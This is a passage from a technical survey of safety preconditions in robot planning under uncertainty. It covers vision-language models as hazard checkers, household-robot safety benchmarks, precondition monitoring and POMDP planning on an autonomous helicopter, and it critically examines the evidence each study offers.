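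A late reading can be wrong even if the sensor is perfect. The controller can reduce this risk by recording when and where the sensor took each reading and discarding old readings once the robot has moved. An empty reading may mean that the sensor has failed or that the robot has no feasible action. In both cases, the robot has no permission to continue and needs a fallback.

### Preconditions judged by vision-language models

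Some preconditions, such as "the cup is empty", are hard to test with a purpose-built sensor. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text as output, can check many such conditions without special training.

*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a planner called BKLVA. Each predicate, or true-or-false fact about an object, can be known true, known false, or unknown. A precondition that requires a fact to be known true applies the all-states rule to that fact. If the fact is unknown, the planner can include an action to find out, such as looking into the cup from above, and it plans optimistically, as CLG does.

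Zhao and colleagues ran three simulated tasks ten times each, using real photographs. BKLVA succeeded in all ten trials of a cup-moving task, eight of a drawer-cleaning task and seven of a task that involved weighing boxes. None of the baselines, which used language models to choose actions, succeeded more than once on the drawers or at all on the boxes. Failures included running out of steps as well as illegal actions such as picking up a full cup, so these rates do not measure how often a precondition was false.

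BKLVA's planning model assumes that observations are exact, and it allows an information-gathering action only when the fact it would check is unknown. So if the vision-language model wrongly judges that there is no cliff to the south, the planner cannot schedule another look. A later image may correct the error, but only if it happens to show the cliff.

*EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) measured how accurately such models classify proposed actions in a pictured scene as safe or risky. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe. On 329 real images, the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 58.4% of the time. It also classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky, so a robot that relied on it would refuse most safe actions. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 was right 55.5% of the time.

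Choi and colleagues trained two small models to raise fewer false alarms. The better one was right in 54.3% of the 329 cases, so it made no fewer errors than Gemini, though the mix of errors was different.

Another test used sequences of actions in simulated homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 88.2% of the unsafe steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. If its misses were independent, it would have about a 72% chance of missing at least one of ten unsafe steps. GPT-5.1 recognised 64.2% of the unsafe steps. Newer models may do better, but a designer would have to measure their error rates in the same way.

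These judgements have only two values, safe and unsafe. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the image shows every relevant hazard and may miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. A third value for "unknown" would let the robot look around before acting, as BKLVA does.

### Hazards that the precondition omits

If nobody writes a precondition for a hazard, the measured violation rate can be zero while the robot causes harm. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the robot's actions with a separate list of hazards.

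*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether household robots controlled by vision-language models take safety precautions at the right time. Its 161 simulated scenarios contain 388 safety risks. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before a particular step, and the rest require one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. In one scenario, the robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be dirty. It must clean the plate first, and a check of the final state alone would not catch a robot that cleaned the plate after putting the apple on it.

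Lu and colleagues gave the models a general reminder about safety, an instruction to identify the risks before planning, or the exact safety conditions. Each cell shows the share of required precautions the robot took before the risky step, then the share of tasks it completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17%, 34% | 45%, 34% | 94%, 68% |
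| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 43% | 63%, 53% | 100%, 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24%, 39% | 52%, 34% | 91%, 66% |

The models mostly followed the conditions they were given but often failed to work them out themselves. The 100% score calls for some caution because the measure counts only the risky steps that the robot reaches. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also scored 100% with the exact conditions but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks. GPT-4o's 94% shows that a written instruction is not a hard constraint. A program that checked the same conditions in the simulator and blocked the risky step could have prevented the remaining violations.

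*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on hazards that depend on how objects are arranged. For instance, moving a table with a vase on it is dangerous unless the robot moves the vase first. A run counts as safe only if each safety condition holds in the state just before the risky action, which is how a precondition works. In the 248 cases with such hazards, GPT-5.4 completed the task 73% of the time on average and completed it safely 40% of the time. The averages were 70% and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 58% and 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

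Yang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to spatial relations, because most models did far better on comparison tasks without them. The container results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 safely completed 34% of those tasks when the hazard depended on a spatial relation and only 3% when it did not. More detailed safety prompts helped some models but sometimes reduced the number of tasks they finished.

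The benchmark *GuardianBench* (2026) pairs the same image with a safe and an unsafe instruction, so a model cannot succeed by relying on the image alone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recorded runs of models that control a robot directly against eight families of safety constraints, and separately counts runs that complete the task but violate a constraint.

Hazard lists in benchmarks are incomplete too. Lu and colleagues began with safety principles that GPT-4o extracted from household scenes, then removed risks that were extremely rare or hard to simulate. Their simulator also has no people moving around and creating new hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators.

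### Which preconditions to re-check, and when

A precondition that was true when the robot made its plan may become false before the robot acts. The robot could keep checking the preconditions of all its future actions, but this takes time and energy. If it checks only the next action's preconditions, it may discover a problem when the good alternatives are no longer available.

Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats this choice as a POMDP. The planner needs to know how likely each precondition is to fail, how accurate and costly each check is, and what the best alternative plan is worth at each point. For a single, perfectly accurate check, the expected value of the information is:

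Pr(failure) · (value of the best alternative now − value after an attempted action fails)

Suppose the path ahead of the coast guard robot has collapsed with probability 0.1. A detour from the last junction is worth 8, but if the robot finds the collapse only on arrival, the remaining plan is worth 2. A check at the junction is worth 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6, so the robot should make it if doing so reduces the plan's value by less than that. If an earlier detour would be worth 12, an earlier check adds at most 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 0.4, because a check at the junction could still detect the collapse. The path could also collapse after the earlier check.

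This calculation gives failure a finite penalty, so it can favour skipping a safety check. If a fall has a value of −1,000 and the probability of a collapse is 0.0001, the check at the junction is worth about 0.1. A robot that maximised expected value would skip the check if making it reduced that value by 0.5. Under a hard constraint, the final check before a dangerous action must be compulsory, but the planner can use Boutilier's method to choose additional earlier checks.

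Solving the full monitoring problem is impractical even for short plans. One three-step example took 9,608 seconds on a 550 MHz computer. Boutilier's approximation solves a small problem for each precondition and combines the answers during execution. It took about six seconds on the same example. Its decisions were within 5% of the optimal value on average and within 17% in the worst case tested. The approximation took about four hours on a 400-step plan.

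The simplest way to combine the answers is to abandon the plan if any one precondition looks too doubtful. This can overlook small risks that add up. If ten preconditions each have an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one fails about 40% of the time. An adjusted version accounts for later risks and improved the value by nearly 11% on average for some beliefs in a five-step problem. Both versions assume that preconditions fail independently, but one storm could close several paths at once.

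### What a fallback must satisfy

When a check fails or a shield permits no action, the robot still has to do something. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous operation or returning control to a person, where the system allows it. They also recommend measuring before deployment how often the robot reaches such situations. For a fallback to be safe, it has to meet several conditions:

- It is feasible in every state where the robot might need it, including states that a faulty belief has ruled out.
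- It does not depend on the sensor or program that has failed.
- It keeps the robot safe until help or better information arrives.
- The robot can complete it before reaching the danger.

Stopping meets these conditions on a stable cliff path if the robot stops in time. The better of Choi and colleagues' two small models takes 0.72 seconds for each judgement. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.72 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 0.5 metres before it stops, so it must begin the check at least 1.22 metres from the edge. An aircraft in flight needs a different fallback, such as a safe holding pattern.

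## Physical robots and systems in service

In a field trial, testers can easily document that a robot completed its missions. To show that it violated no safety constraint, they have to define the constraint, measure the robot's true state independently and count the steps that violate the constraint. To show that enforcing the constraint prevented violations, they also need to know what the robot would have done without it.

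Suppose a helicopter may start an automatic landing only below 30 metres, and it makes 100 flights without breaking this rule. If its controller blocked 12 landing commands that the planner issued higher up, the rule prevented 12 violations. If the controller blocked none, the helicopter would have had the same record without the rule. A planner that removes infeasible actions before it chooses never issues a forbidden command, so to find out whether the rule changed its choices, testers would have to run an unconstrained planner on the same recorded inputs and compare the two.

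### A helicopter that searches for a car

Two of the researchers who developed the AC-POMDP also helped put POMDP planning on a real aircraft. *POMDP-based online target detection and recognition for autonomous UAVs* (Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Lesire, 2012) describes a mission in which a Yamaha Rmax, an unmanned helicopter, has to find a particular model of car among several parked cars and land next to it. An onboard program picks out the car in each camera image and compares its outline with 3D templates. The program makes mistakes, so the car's identity is a hidden part of the state. The planner knows the helicopter's zone and height, and the model assumes every move succeeds.

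In 2012 the results still came from simulation, and outdoor flights were just beginning. *Multi-Target Detection and Recognition by UAVs Using Online POMDPs* (Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Lesire, 2013) reported real flights with a revised model.

| | 2012 model | 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | 3 | 3 |
| Heights | 30 m and 40 m | 30 m and 40 m |
| Cars | two | at most one in each zone |
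| Possible identities | target, other | model A, B or C |
| States | 433 | 385 |
| Actions | 7 | 7 |
| Observations | 4 | 5 |
| Duration of an action in simulation | 4–6 s | 8–10 s |

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues estimated the recognition program's error rates from more than 500 outdoor images for each state. In one state with a model A car, the program identified the car correctly 68% of the time. It reported model C 14% of the time, an unidentified car 12%, model B 6% and no car 0.6%. They also calculated confidence intervals for these rates, but the planner uses only the estimates. They ruled out learning by trial and error, partly because the helicopter was too expensive to risk.

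### Planning during the flight

If designers know the problem before take-off, they can compute the policy on the ground and examine it at leisure. The 2013 paper gives the example of a project that used a POMDP to generate collision-avoidance logic for unmanned aircraft. The car search does not allow this, because the helicopter discovers the zones only after take-off. It therefore builds its POMDP in the air and plans while it flies:

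1. Before the first action, the planner works on the initial belief for a fixed time.
2. The helicopter starts the best action found so far.
3. During that action, the planner works out which belief would follow each possible observation and improves the policy for each of these beliefs.
4. When the action ends, the helicopter updates its belief and requests the next action.
5. If the planner has no action ready for that belief, a default policy supplies one.

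The default policy uses QMDP, an approximation that chooses actions as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next action. It is quick to compute but may choose poorly when the helicopter needs more information.

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues tested the method in 50 simulated missions for each setting. The simulations ran the helicopter's own software on images from real flights, so they included real recognition errors. Planning during actions shortened the mission by at least 30% compared with pausing to plan before each action. The default policy supplied fewer than 20% of the actions.

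The 2013 version divides planning time in proportion to the probability of each observation. If an action takes eight seconds and the car in view is already certain to be model A, the planner spends about 5.4 seconds preparing for the correct reading and 0.05 seconds preparing for "no car". This is a sensible way to raise the average reward, but it leaves the least time to prepare for rare events. A hard constraint must hold after those events too, so it cannot depend on how much time the planner had to optimise.

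### One documented flight

The 2013 paper describes one flight step by step. The helicopter started over zone 1 at 30 metres, and its target, a model C car, was in zone 3.

| Step | Action | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | climb to 40 m | car not identified |
| 2 | change view | no car |
| 3 | fly to zone 2 | model A |
| 4 | change view | model A |
| 5 | change view | model A |
| 6 | fly to zone 3 | model C |
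| 7 | change view | model C |
| 8 | land | no car, the only reading the model allows after landing |

The helicopter landed in the correct zone after two readings of "model C". If the program recognises model C as reliably as model A, each such reading multiplies the odds of C over A by about 5, and two independent readings multiply them by about 25. But a change of view moves the helicopter only about 10 degrees around the zone, so two images of the same car in the same light may share an error. In that case, the planner gives the second reading too much weight.

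Carvalho Chanel and colleagues refer to several real flights but do not report how many they flew or how many succeeded. One success is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, at 95% confidence. A later paper, *A Robotic Execution Framework for Online Probabilistic (Re)Planning* (Carvalho Chanel, Lesire and Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2014), shows a target-recognition flight with the same eight actions and the same readings, so it is almost certainly the same flight. Wang and colleagues ran their Fetch robot only ten times, but they reported that one run failed, so readers can at least estimate a failure rate.

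### Height and landing limits

The planner did not treat the height limits as preconditions. In both models, the helicopter may land at any time and in any zone. The thesis example allows it to land only from below 30 metres and to change zones only at 30 metres or higher. The documented flight would have broken this landing rule, because the helicopter was at 40 metres when the planner issued the command to land. The autopilot may have handled the descent safely as part of the landing, but the papers do not describe what checks it made.

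The flight respected the rule for changing zones, but the designers included no height below 30 metres in the model. The planner therefore had no way to break the rule, and a precondition would have made no difference.

Even if the planner had enforced both rules, the flights would have been a weak test of preconditions on hidden states. The model treats the helicopter's height as known, so checking a height limit takes only a lookup. A rule about the car would have been a better test, because the car's identity is hidden. But under the all-states rule, the precondition "the target is in this zone" would have kept the helicopter from ever landing, because the program can mistake a model A for a model C.

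In 2012, Carvalho Chanel and colleagues instead gave a correct landing a reward of 10 and any other landing a penalty of 100. If p is the probability that the target is in the zone, the expected reward for landing is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 0.91. A penalty is reasonable here because landing beside the wrong car ends the mission but doesn't damage the helicopter.

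Fuel is a more serious case. The 2012 paper reports that operators require a policy never to endanger the aircraft, for example by running out of fuel, but the model has no variable for the remaining fuel. It applies a fixed penalty to each move, which discourages long routes but gives the planner no information about how much fuel is left. To forbid an empty tank, the designers would have to add the fuel level to the state. With 20 levels, the 433 states would become more than 8,600. The level might also be uncertain, since the researchers found fuel consumption hard to measure precisely. Fuel was probably not a concern in the simulated missions in 2013, which had a limit of three minutes.

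None of the three papers reports how often a safety rule was violated, and those from 2012 and 2013 leave the aviation authorities' safety constraints to future work. The flights are good evidence that a POMDP planner can run on board a helicopter and complete a mission. They cannot show that preconditions kept the helicopter safe, because the planner's model had none of the relevant ones.

### Execution control on a robot

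Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues cite a 2007 rover architecture by Ingrand and colleagues as an example of execution control that could supply feasibility readings. Its execution control software is separate from the planner and protects the robot from damage. For an AC-POMDP, the controller must do more than accept or reject commands, because a full reading requires it to check every action at every step. In the car search, that means seven checks per step instead of one. A controller that checks only the chosen action can still block a violation, but it identifies infeasible actions only one at a time, and the planner may have to choose again.

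The 2014 paper turns the method of planning during flight into a general framework called AMPLE. One part of the program runs the solver in the background. The other handles execution. It has the solver prepare for future beliefs, retrieves the next action and starts it. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues state that AMPLE always returns a safe, optimised action on time, but the mechanism they describe guarantees only that some action will be ready, not that it meets a safety constraint. They define a function app(a), the set of states in which action a is applicable, but the published execution procedure does not check it before starting an action. They also do not specify whether an action is applicable in a belief only if it is applicable in all of the belief's possible states, or if one such state is enough.

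To enforce preconditions in AMPLE, a designer would need to check each action after the program has chosen between the optimised and default policies, because a check inside the solver would miss the default actions. Default actions made up to 20% of the total in the target-recognition simulations. At that rate, a mission of eight actions would include 1.6 default actions on average.

Feasibility readings would also leave less time to plan for each future belief. With five possible observations, the planner has an average of two seconds per future belief during a ten-second action. If each observation could come with any of four feasibility readings, there would be 20 future beliefs and half a second for each. The planner could save time by ignoring combinations that the model rules out or by using the relaxed backup.

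AMPLE offers some help with model errors because its execution engine can request plans for situations that the model treats as unreachable. For example, it could prepare for a gust that carries the helicopter into the wrong zone, even though the model assumes that every move succeeds. Someone still has to anticipate the gust, and the belief update has to detect it when it happens. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues suggest a similar extension for safety, which would also plan for improbable faults and for states where the robot might violate a safety property. This would make a good response more likely to be ready, but it would not forbid any action.

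They also argue against computing complete policies in advance, because such policies guarantee success only if the model is accurate, and models of real robots rarely are. This objection is strong against a guarantee that the robot will reach its goal on schedule, but weaker against a shield's safety proof, which does not depend on exact probabilities. The drawback of an incomplete policy is that the planner cannot rule out a dead end until it has examined an action's later consequences.

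### Emergency landings

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues also used AMPLE in real flights for an emergency-landing mission. In the scenario, a fault such as the loss of one of two engines forces the helicopter to land within about ten minutes. The helicopter maps the ground below and identifies flat areas. It can then fly to one of them, scan the area from a lower height to estimate whether landing there is possible, or attempt to land.

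Carvalho Chanel and colleagues estimated that computing a full policy before acting would take the helicopter's 1 GHz processor, in the worst case, about 1.5 hours for 5 areas, 4 months for 10 and more than 700,000 years for 20. With AMPLE, the helicopter can begin to act while the solver is still working. In simulations with data from the flights, missions finished within the time limit, but about 60% of the actions came from the default policy, so a proof about the optimised policy would have covered fewer than half of them. The paper does not report the number of flights or count unsafe landing attempts.

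The planner uses an ordinary Markov decision process for this mission, so the flights do not test planning with hidden states. Still, the mission shows why a hard precondition on landing can be difficult to apply. A damaged helicopter cannot keep hovering until it is certain the ground is safe, because the fault may also increase its fuel consumption. If landing were allowed only on ground known to be safe, and no scan could confirm that, the helicopter would stay in the air until its fuel ran out.
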